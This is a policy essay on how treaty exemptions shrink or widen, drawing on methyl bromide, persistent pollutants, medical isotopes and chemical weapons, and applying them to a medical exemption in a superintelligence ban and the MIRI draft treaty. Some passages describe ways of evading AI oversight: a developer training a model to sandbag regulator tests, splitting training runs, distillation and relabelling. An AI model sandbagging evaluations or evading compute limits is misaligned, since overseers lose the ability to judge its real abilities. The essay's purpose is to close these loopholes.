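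Farmers who used methyl bromide had strong political support in the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes how American agribusiness sought exemptions while environmental groups and some other countries resisted. For 2005 the United States received exemptions for 9,553 tonnes, about 60% of the total exempted worldwide.

Governments treated quarantine and pre-shipment uses differently. These treatments keep foreign pests out of a country or clear pests from goods just before export. The 1992 amendment exempted them entirely from the controls, with no limit or end date. TEAP's *Quarantine and Preshipment Taskforce Final Report* (2009) explains that governments knew of no alternatives for many of these treatments and feared disrupting trade. Governments did not define "quarantine" or "pre-shipment" at the time.

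The table combines approvals for developed and developing countries from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The quarantine figures from 2010 come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

| Year | Critical uses approved (tonnes) | Quarantine and pre-shipment use (tonnes) |
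|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 12,207 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | about 10,900 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | – |
| 2009 | 5,255 | – |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 10,956 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 9,700 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 8,854 |
| 2013 | 611 | 9,823 |
| 2014 | 484 | 11,122 |
| 2015 | 745 | 8,174 |
| 2016 | 658 | 8,351 |
| 2017 | 290 | 9,899 |
| 2018 | 245 | 10,684 |
| 2019 | 117 | 8,993 |
| 2020 | 89 | 9,540 |
| 2021 | 70 | 10,573 |
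| 2022 | 44 | 7,867 |
| 2023 | 53 | 7,973 |
| 2024 | 4 | 8,003 |
| 2025 | 3 | Reporting incomplete |

Critical uses rose in 2015 because developing countries reached their deadline and began asking for exemptions. The last exemption was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, governments noted Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026, and nobody else has applied since.

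Refusals explain little of this decline. From 2005 to 2014, developed countries asked for about 69,200 tonnes and got about 59,400, a cut of 14%. Over the same period, their annual requests fell by 97%. Countries had to justify their requests again each year to experts who knew what farmers elsewhere were using. This may have discouraged requests, but the table doesn't separate that effect from the effect of better alternatives.

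Approvals also fell faster than actual use, because farmers could use old stocks. American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's exemption for the following year. Some use may continue illegally. TEAP's 2026 report mentions surveys that found unreported uses. It also mentions unexplained emissions from China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year.

Quarantine use of methyl bromide fell by about a third between 2006 and 2024, so an exemption without limits doesn't have to grow. But many users kept using it long after they could have switched. In 2009 TEAP estimated that alternatives could technically replace perhaps 80% of quarantine use. The Ozone Secretariat's *Final report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2009), a summary of the same study, gives several reasons why users hadn't switched. Methyl bromide was cheap and plentiful, some alternatives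 had no patent protection to reward a company for developing them, and importing countries' rules often favoured methyl bromide or required it.

National rules did more than the treaty to reduce quarantine use. New Zealand's use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 in 2022, as the country tightened emission limits and exporters changed how they treated logs. Some of that fumigation moved to India, where the logs arrive. China cut its use by about two-thirds between 2010 and 2024, while India's more than quadrupled. Brazil signalled in 2009 that it would soon stop, but reported 108 tonnes in 2024.

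### One use under two labels

Plant nurseries fumigate soil to sell disease-free young plants. The United States is the only country that classifies this as a quarantine use, according to TEAP's 2026 report. Other countries treated it as a controlled use, and their growers phased it out through the critical-use process. Canada therefore had to justify its last 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants to an international panel, while American nurseries could use an exemption with no limit. In 2009 TEAP estimated American use at up to 1,476 tonnes. It seems to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figures.

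This is close to a controlled comparison, because the chemical and the job are the same but the legal category differs. Soils, pests and local pesticide rules also differ, so the category may not explain everything. Canada took until 2025 to stop because Prince Edward Island, concerned about its groundwater, did not allow the alternative fumigants that worked elsewhere. The American classification also shows that relabelling does not require deception. The United States gave reasons for it, and the treaty had created the exemption without defining the term.

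### Raw materials and laboratories

The treaty has two more exemptions, both open-ended, and use under them has moved in opposite directions. Factories may use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, on the theory that the process consumes nearly all of them. According to the Ozone Secretariat, this use grew from about 1.06 million tonnes in 2010 to 1.95 million in 2024, excluding HFCs, which the treaty controls for their effect on the climate. Laboratories may also use small amounts for research and chemical analysis. Their use fell from 349 tonnes to 100 over the same years, although the exemption now has no end date.

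An exempt use can therefore decline for reasons other than an expiry date. Laboratories needed the chemicals less and less, while manufacturers had a growing market for the products they made from them.

### Five-year exemptions in the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. When its members add a chemical, they can list specific exemptions for particular uses. A country that wants one enters its name in a public register. The exemption normally expires five years after the ban on that chemical takes effect, but the other members can extend it by up to five years if the country justifies the extension. Once no country is registered for a use, none can register for it again.

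This worked well for several of the original pesticides. China, for example, had exemptions to use chlordane and mirex against termites. It banned both in May 2009, when the first five-year period ended. Most countries had already stopped using these old pesticides by then, so the deadline stopped only the last few users.

The convention also has "acceptable purposes", which don't expire after five years. PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and metal plating, had a long list of them when members restricted it in 2009. Ten years later they removed all but one, an insect bait for leaf-cutting ants, which is still allowed. Periodic review can evidently shrink an exemption that has no expiry date.

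Members can also choose a longer period from the start. When they banned the related chemical PFOA in 2019, they gave most exempt uses, including some medical devices, five years. But they let manufacturers use a PFOA-related compound to make certain pharmaceutical products until 2036 at the latest, with regular reviews. Negotiators can therefore weaken an expiry rule by accepting a late date, and medicine is a good argument for doing so.

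### Medical isotopes

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive material, in about 80% of nuclear medicine scans. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers used to make mainly by putting highly enriched uranium in a reactor. Much of this uranium was suitable for bombs and came from the United States. Low-enriched uranium, which is below 20% uranium-235, can produce the same isotope, but producers had to redesign their equipment and process more uranium to use it.

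In 1992 Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium. Foreign users could get it only if no suitable low-enriched material was available, and they had to promise to switch once it was. In 2005, after lobbying by isotope producers, Congress waived these conditions for medical isotope production in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Supporters said the restrictions threatened patients' supplies. The exemption widened for a medical reason, as critics of a medical exemption for AI would predict.

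The same law ordered a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. In 2009 they concluded that producers could convert to low-enriched uranium, and that doing so would probably raise the isotope's cost by less than 10% for most large producers. Old reactors in Canada and the Netherlands then closed for repairs, causing severe shortages. The 2005 waiver had not protected patients from the shortages, and Congress now wanted new sources of supply.

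The American Medical Isotopes Production Act, which Congress passed in December 2012, funded the production of medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium and set a seven-year deadline for ending exports of that uranium. The energy secretary could extend the deadline by up to six years if isotope supplies were too low. The government extended it once, in January 2020, then certified that supplies were sufficient and let the ban take effect in January 2022.

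By then South African and Australian producers were selling isotopes made with low-enriched uranium, and the main Dutch producer had switched to it too. Patients still got the same scans with these isotopes. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, had paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without highly enriched uranium.

### Which conditions mattered

The table compares the conditions that might explain why these exemptions shrank. It covers the original pesticides under the Stockholm Convention, not the chemicals that members added later.

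| Condition | Inhalers | Critical uses | Quarantine uses | Stockholm pesticides | Medical isotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working substitute | Yes, after some years | Yes, for nearly all crops | For perhaps 80% by 2009 | Mostly | Yes |
| Firms that profit from it | Yes, with patents | Some | Few | Some | Yes, with public money |
| Repeated justification | Every year | Every year | No | To get an extension | For each export, but weaker after 2005 |
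| Independent technical review | Yes | Yes | Yes, without power over use | Limited | One major study |
| Fixed quantities | Yes | Yes | No | No | No overall limit |
| Automatic expiry | After each approved period | Every year | No | After five years | After seven years, extendable |
| Result | Ended | Ended | Fell by a third | Mostly ended | Ended for US exports |

Ending an exemption that people depend on seems to require a working substitute. Each exemption that ended had one by then, though not necessarily at the start. Inhaler makers developed theirs partly because they knew the exemption wouldn't last. Governments can narrow an exemption without a substitute, as nuclear suppliers did with peaceful nuclear rights and Congress began to do with hemp. But those governments were willing to leave some users without what they wanted, which is much harder to do when the users are sick.

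But quarantine fumigation shows that a substitute isn't enough. Something also has to make users switch, either a date when the exemption ends or a duty to keep justifying it. The two overlap, because the holder of a one-year permit has to apply again. The isotope exemption ended with a single deadline and no yearly applications, so annual justification is helpful but probably not necessary.

Independent review helps shrink exemptions when it feeds into a decision. TEAP studied quarantine uses as carefully as critical ones, but its finding that most quarantine uses were replaceable had little effect because nobody needed its approval. Exemptions shrink faster when companies profit from a substitute, though governments can partly fill that role by paying for its development. Fixed quantities make it easy to see whether an exemption is growing, but the Stockholm and isotope exemptions ended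 without them.

These conclusions are tentative. Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and the table has only five cases. The conditions also tend to occur together, since the governments that demanded yearly applications also set quantities and appointed experts. Most importantly, four of the five cases were included because the exemption ended. Other exemptions may have had a substitute and an expiry date and survived anyway, which would show that even the two together are not enough to end an exemption.

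### Which conditions medical AI could meet

Legislators could write four of the conditions into a superintelligence ban: repeated justification, technical review, fixed quantities and expiry. Training compute is a natural quantity to limit. Some firms would also profit from selling a substitute for ever larger general models. Companies that sell specialised drug-discovery software would gain if hospitals and drugmakers could no longer rely on such models, although many build their software on general models themselves.

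Finding a substitute is the difficult part. CFCs could be replaced in inhalers because their ability to propel medicine didn't depend on the chlorine that destroys ozone. Low-enriched uranium likewise yields the same medical isotope as highly enriched uranium. But the broad abilities that make a general AI model useful to scientists are also much of what makes a more capable version dangerous, so a substitute with all of them would raise the same concern.

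Substitutes already exist for single tasks, such as reading scans, and a regulator could remove those tasks from an exemption one at a time, as the FDA removed drugs from its list of essential inhalers. The nearest substitute for work that combines many tasks is a team of scientists using several specialised programs, which would be slower and more expensive. How far the exemption could shrink would depend on whether that substitute counts as "economically feasible".

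The rule about existing stocks could be more useful for AI than it was for chemicals. Governments were not supposed to approve new methyl bromide if existing stocks would do, but farmers eventually used those up. A trained model can be copied and doesn't run out, so a regulator could refuse a new training run whenever an existing general model was good enough for the medical purpose. The MIRI draft would already let people keep using such models.

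A substitute for an asthma inhaler is easier to judge than a substitute for most of what people hope to get from AI. Doctors knew what a CFC inhaler did, so they could test whether a new one did it as well. Isotope producers could check that their product was identical. An exemption for AI that might cure pancreatic cancer would protect a benefit that nobody has yet, so there would be nothing to test a substitute against. As long as patients were still dying, a laboratory could say that the existing tools had failed and that the next model might succeed. An exemption for established uses could shrink as the inhaler exemption did, but one for finding cures probably could not.

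## Drafting an exemption that stays its size

People who write a medical exemption into a superintelligence ban decide what it covers, how long it lasts and who may change it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans poisons that medical researchers sometimes need, so it offers two models for keeping such an exemption small. One allows only amounts suited to the permitted purpose, and the other sets a fixed limit of one tonne.

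### Purposes joined to quantities

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and "other peaceful purposes".

Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A plastics plant may hold tonnes of it. A university with the same amount would have trouble justifying that much for research, even if its research was real.

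A superintelligence ban could likewise permit a model for medical research only if the kind of model and the amount of training suit that research. This makes relabelling harder, because a new label doesn't change the size of a training run. The judges in the whaling case arrived at a similar test by interpreting the treaty, but a drafter can write it into the law from the start.

The test is weak by itself because people can disagree about what is consistent with a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar formula, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, but it sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining. AI adds another difficulty, because a laboratory could justify a general model of almost any size, as the drug-discovery example showed.

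### The one-tonne cap

For the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1, the convention adds fixed limits. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out these limits, which cover nerve agents, mustard gas and a few toxins:

| Who has the chemical | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory making it for research or medicine | Under 100 grams a year | No declaration or routine inspection |
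| Another approved facility | 10 kilograms a year | Declaration and inspection |
| The country's single small-scale facility | The national limit, with no reaction vessel above 100 litres | Declaration and inspection |
| The whole country | One tonne at any time, and one tonne acquired in any year | Declarations to OPCW |

The cap applies no matter how good the reason for exceeding it. It limits growth in total volume, which a purpose test would not prevent because a hundred sincere projects could each pass.

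Permitted work with Schedule 1 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention has stayed small. OPCW (2025) counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024, and governments declared 29 international transfers of these chemicals for 2023. India's national authority, NACWC, lists one Schedule 1 facility in 2007 and two in 2023, while the number of Indian plants in the convention's category for ordinary organic chemicals rose from 360 to 602.

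The cap may be only part of the explanation, because few companies have any use for nerve agents. When eight countries eliminated their declared stockpiles of about 70,500 tonnes, they kept less than three tonnes for permitted purposes. Demand for powerful medical AI would be much stronger. A cap also can't stop a government that lies. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and 19 remained unresolved.

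The rules cause some delay for legitimate users. Both governments must normally give 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. One of these chemicals is saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that doctors also use in diagnosis, as the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) explains. In 1999 governments dropped the waiting period for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, but they still have to report these shipments, and the rules for everything else stayed the same.

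A cap on AI would have to work differently from a cap on nerve agent. A tonne of nerve agent could kill many people, but far fewer than the thousands of tonnes that armies once held. A single AI training run could produce the banned system, so the important limit is the one on each run. A yearly national total would only control how many such runs take place.

### Closed lists

A closed list exempts only the items it names, so it is harder for a regulator to read broadly. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. For less dangerous chemicals, it adds the open-ended phrase "other peaceful purposes".

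A list of exempt uses gives little protection if its items are vague. "Medical research" could cover a general model that biologists use, while "predicting whether a compound is toxic" could not easily. But precise items leave out uses nobody thought of. If a law named drug discovery but not vaccines, vaccine researchers might have to wait for an amendment during a pandemic.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers more than the chemicals it lists. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists chemicals so that inspectors know what to monitor, not to define chemical weapons. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, according to Costanzi Research, but using them as weapons was already illegal. By contrast, the American hemp law limited only one form of THC. A superintelligence ban would be safer with a broad definition of the banned system and a short list of exceptions.

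### Tests that companies learn to pass

Lawmakers could also limit an exempt model's capabilities. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which responds to a draft California policy report, recommends using training compute as a first filter and then testing capabilities, which track risk more closely than compute does. An exempt medical model might have to score below set levels on tests of hacking and AI research.

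Companies would then work to pass the test. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) makes this point about relaxation conditions, the events that would trigger a higher compute limit under a treaty. He expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting such a condition "irrespective of the intent behind it".

The same would happen with an exemption. Suppose a law exempts models if at least a fifth of their training data is biomedical. A laboratory with 12 trillion words of general text could qualify by adding 3 trillion words of machine-written biology, and its model would be just as general as before.

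Capability tests take more effort to satisfy, but a model can pass one and still be dangerous. Finke describes a safety test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the regulator's questions without removing the underlying ability.

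Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and having outsiders run them, but companies would then be less sure of qualifying. A small developer might abandon a harmless project because it couldn't risk paying for a training run and then failing the test.

### When an expiry date matters

A sunset clause ends an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it. It doesn't prevent the exemption from widening before then, but it gives opponents a chance to undo any widening when the term ends. How much that helps depends on how likely renewal is.

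Suppose each term lasts five years and the chance of renewal is *q* every time. The exemption certainly gets its first term, gets a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of terms is

1 + q + q² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

so the expected life is 5 ÷ (1 − q) years.

| Chance of renewal | Expected life | Chance of lasting more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
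| 20% | 6.25 years | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 years | 6% |
| 80% | 25 years | 41% |
| 90% | 50 years | 66% |
| 95% | 100 years | 81% |

A sunset clause really limits an exemption if the chance of renewal is 50%, but at 90% the exemption is close to permanent. A one-year term with a 90% chance of renewal has the same expected life as a five-year term with a 50% chance, but legislators who vote on the exemption every year may start renewing it without much thought.

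The chance of renewal will probably rise as companies and patients come to depend on the exemption. If it is 50% the first time and 90% after that, the exemption's expected life is 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 years, three times as long as if the chance stayed at 50%. The first renewal may therefore be opponents' best chance to end it. Drafters can help them by requiring a recorded vote and a new application for each renewal, so that the exemption ends if nobody acts.

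Finke says a fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. He also warns that an end date lets interested parties know when to concentrate their lobbying. He still recommends a five-year treaty limiting AI, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

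His time limit applies to the ban, so companies are free to build once it expires. A sunset clause for a medical exemption has the opposite effect, because companies have to stop when the exemption expires. If both ended on the same date, companies could offer to support renewing the ban in return for a wider exemption.

An expiry date on the exemption makes investment riskier. A drug company may be unwilling to build its research around a model that it might be unable to replace in five years. Legislators could let people keep using models trained before the exemption expired, but then the expiry date wouldn't stop anyone from using a dangerous model that already existed.

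### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. If a law exempts medical research and the regulator has to prove that a project isn't medical, a plausible medical label may be enough to keep the project exempt. The label is much less likely to be enough if the company has to prove that its project qualifies.

Weil and colleagues list other choices in designing an exemption process, including whether approval is permanent and whether the company, a third party or the regulator grants it. Letting companies certify themselves would make relabelling easy.

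Under Article II of the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A developer who trained an oversized model without permission could not excuse it by pointing to a medical aim.

A company can weaken the burden of proof by controlling the evidence, for instance by running twenty tests and submitting the best three. Legislators can weaken it by setting a deadline after which an application counts as approved. The paperwork also favours large companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by exempting laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year, and a compute threshold can exempt small training runs in the same way.

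Independent reviewers can check a company's evidence, and publishing their reasons makes it easier to notice if the exemption is gradually widening. If they approve one large model because smaller ones missed toxic compounds, the next applicant should have to show a similar failure. But applicants can study published decisions to learn what to write, as Japan did after the whaling judgment. Reviewers who hope to work for a laboratory may be lenient, companies may insist on so much secrecy that the published reasons contain little information, and even honest review delays useful research.

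### Rules for changing and interpreting an exemption

A law can make an exemption harder to widen than to narrow. For example, it could let a regulator remove items from the exemption's list but let only the legislature add them. This guards against both amendments and broad readings, provided the restriction also covers guidance documents and decisions not to enforce. Otherwise a regulator could widen the exemption without formally changing it, as the FDA did with medical software.

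This device works better in a treaty than in an ordinary statute, because a later legislature can usually repeal a statutory rule by the same majority that passed it. The device also delays justified changes. If researchers showed that a class of large biology models was harmless, patients would still have to wait for the slower procedure.

Anti-evasion clauses forbid rearranging an activity to keep it just inside a limit. The MIRI draft bars governments from splitting up groups of chips to avoid monitoring, and restricts research into training methods designed to get around its compute thresholds. It also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, so a company couldn't add an enormous medical training run to an old model.

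The draft's definition of a training run doesn't specify whether inspectors should add up successive runs on the same model. A company might argue that it stayed within a threshold by doing ten runs, each just below it. Counting all of a model's training would close that gap. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is harder to address because the small model can gain abilities with little training of its own. A broad clause against evasion would cover more ways around the limit, but honest researchers who split a run for technical reasons might not know whether they were breaking the law.

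A purpose clause states what an exemption is for, so that regulators and courts can settle unclear cases. Weil and colleagues suggest such clauses to stop agencies from extending AI rules too far, and a similar clause could stop agencies from extending an exemption too far. It might read: "This exemption allows medical research to continue without increasing the general capabilities of AI." The clause would place little burden on legitimate users, but judges often give general statements of purpose less weight than specific wording.

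A dispute about the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how interpretation can narrow an exemption. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define "law enforcement". During the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, Russian forces pumped an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system into the building, and more than 120 hostages died. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department said some countries were using the exemption to conceal weapons work.

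In December 2021 the members voted 85 to 10 to interpret the exemption more narrowly, which didn't require amending the treaty. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) concludes that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. It relies partly on the rule about types and quantities, and on scientific advice that a safe dose is hard to deliver through the air.

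Russia's envoy objected that the decision named no chemicals, although about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and other fields, TASS reported. The lack of a list creates some uncertainty, and the decision came 19 years after the siege, but it covers only aerosols for law enforcement and explicitly leaves other permitted uses unaffected.

### The carve-out power in the MIRI draft

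Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft treaty lets the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the treaty from day to day, grant exceptions to the training limits. The clause is only two sentences long, but it contains several openings and some safeguards:

| Wording | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "such as" and "other activities" | Opening | Any field could qualify, not just the named ones |
| "medical technology" | Opening | With no definition, it might include a general model that doctors use |
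| "deemed safe by the Director-General" | Opening | One official judges whether an unlisted activity is safe |
| "larger than the Strict Threshold" | Opening | A carve-out can permit a prohibited run, with no upper limit |
| "a presumption of approval" | Opening | For medium-sized runs, the authorities need a reason to refuse |
| "veto power" | Safeguard | Any member of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, can block a carve-out |
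| "with CTB oversight" | Safeguard | The technical body supervises the largest runs |

Other parts of Article IV appear to add protection, since a laboratory couldn't start a project just by calling it medical. American and Chinese inspectors must give written approval for any run above 10^22 operations, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause training if a model shows worrying abilities.

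The veto is weaker than it looks, because a carve-out stands without a vote unless a council member blocks it. An emergency decision to tighten a compute threshold, by contrast, lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The draft also sets no end date for carve-outs. Because the United States and China both have leading laboratories, each might agree not to block the other's medical project in return for the same treatment.

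Article VIII(5) similarly lets the technical body's Research Controls division change the definition of restricted research when conditions change, or when researchers, organizations or governments ask it to. A safety group could use this procedure to ask for tighter rules, but researchers whose work is restricted have more reason to keep asking for looser ones. Under the earlier model of repeated requests, the chance that at least one request succeeds grows with each attempt, even if each has only a small chance of success.

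The main safeguards in Article VIII are the council's veto and the article's limited scope. The article encourages research in medicine and other specific fields as long as that work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The limit therefore covers both the purpose of the research and its effect, which is better than relying on purpose alone. But the division can change which research qualifies without publishing any evidence.

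### A tighter version

A version of Article IV(4) with fewer openings could read:

1. The technical body may authorize training above the Strict Threshold only for medical diagnosis, the discovery of drugs and vaccines, self-driving vehicles, or safety evaluations.
2. The applicant must prove that the type of model and amount of training are no more than the purpose requires, that no existing or smaller model would be adequate, and that trial versions show none of the dangerous abilities in the annex.
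3. No authorized model may receive more than 3 × 10^24 operations of training in total. Authorized training worldwide may not exceed 10^25 operations a year.
4. No one may divide a run, combine models or train on another model's output to avoid these limits.
5. Reviewers with no financial interest in an AI company must publish a recommendation and their reasons. Authorization then requires the approval of every member of the Executive Council.
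6. Each authorization covers one run and lasts one year. The power to grant authorizations ends after five years unless every council member votes to renew it.
7. Any council member may suspend an authorization, remove a purpose or lower a limit. Adding a purpose or raising a limit requires an amendment to the treaty.
8. These exceptions allow the named work to continue without making AI more generally capable. In case of doubt, the technical body must refuse.

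The numbers are illustrative. A limit of 3 × 10^24 would let a laboratory train an equivalent of the Gemma model used in Google's cancer research. The yearly total allows three runs of the maximum size.

Article VIII(5) needs fewer changes. The division could continue to answer questions at any time but consider loosening the rules only once a year, after publishing the request and the evidence. Anyone asking for looser rules would have to show that the research doesn't make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. The division could still tighten the rules immediately.

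### The case for keeping the clause flexible

Scher and colleagues give good reasons for flexibility. They would rather limit what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. That rule is bound to catch some harmless models. A carve-out lets the authorities allow these models, including those for uses nobody foresaw in 2025. Scher and colleagues also worry that overzealous officials could inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

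The tighter clause would make some of those mistakes harder to fix. Even if a model for designing crops were safe and useful, its developer would need a treaty amendment. China or the United States could suspend the other's cancer project to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. A sick person might reasonably think this gives two governments too much power over medical research.

But fixed limits can also become too loose. If better methods doubled what developers could get from the same computation every year, then after five years they could do with 3 × 10^24 operations what takes nearly 10^26 today. The authorities therefore need the power to lower a limit quickly, which the tighter clause gives them.

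Wrongly refusing a medical model could lead to deaths, but wrongly approving a superintelligence might be impossible to undo. This is a strong reason to make the exemption easier to narrow than to widen. If negotiators would accept only one change, a maximum size for exempt training runs would probably help most, because it would still apply if an official misjudged a project or a company convincingly mislabeled one.

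### Would allies still want it?

Tight wording makes an exemption less valuable to some of the groups it is meant to win over. A drug company that wants ever larger models would dislike the cap, and one planning a twenty-year research program would dislike the sunset. Patient groups might object to requiring officials to refuse doubtful cases when people are dying.

Other allies may prefer the tighter version. Under the MIRI clause, a company that makes diagnostic software can't be sure the authorities will ever grant its carve-out. Given a short list with clear conditions, it would know what to expect. Legislators could also permit small, specialized models automatically and keep the strict procedure for large ones, so that most medical software companies would never have to apply.

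The Chemical Weapons Convention combined strict limits with broad support. It has 193 members, and the main trade association of the American chemical industry campaigned for ratification in 1997. The strictest rules affected very few of the association's companies. Governments now declare more than 4,600 ordinary chemical plants worldwide, in addition to the few Schedule 1 facilities. A medical exemption could win similar support from companies that need only small models, but companies that depend on the next general model would be much harder to persuade.
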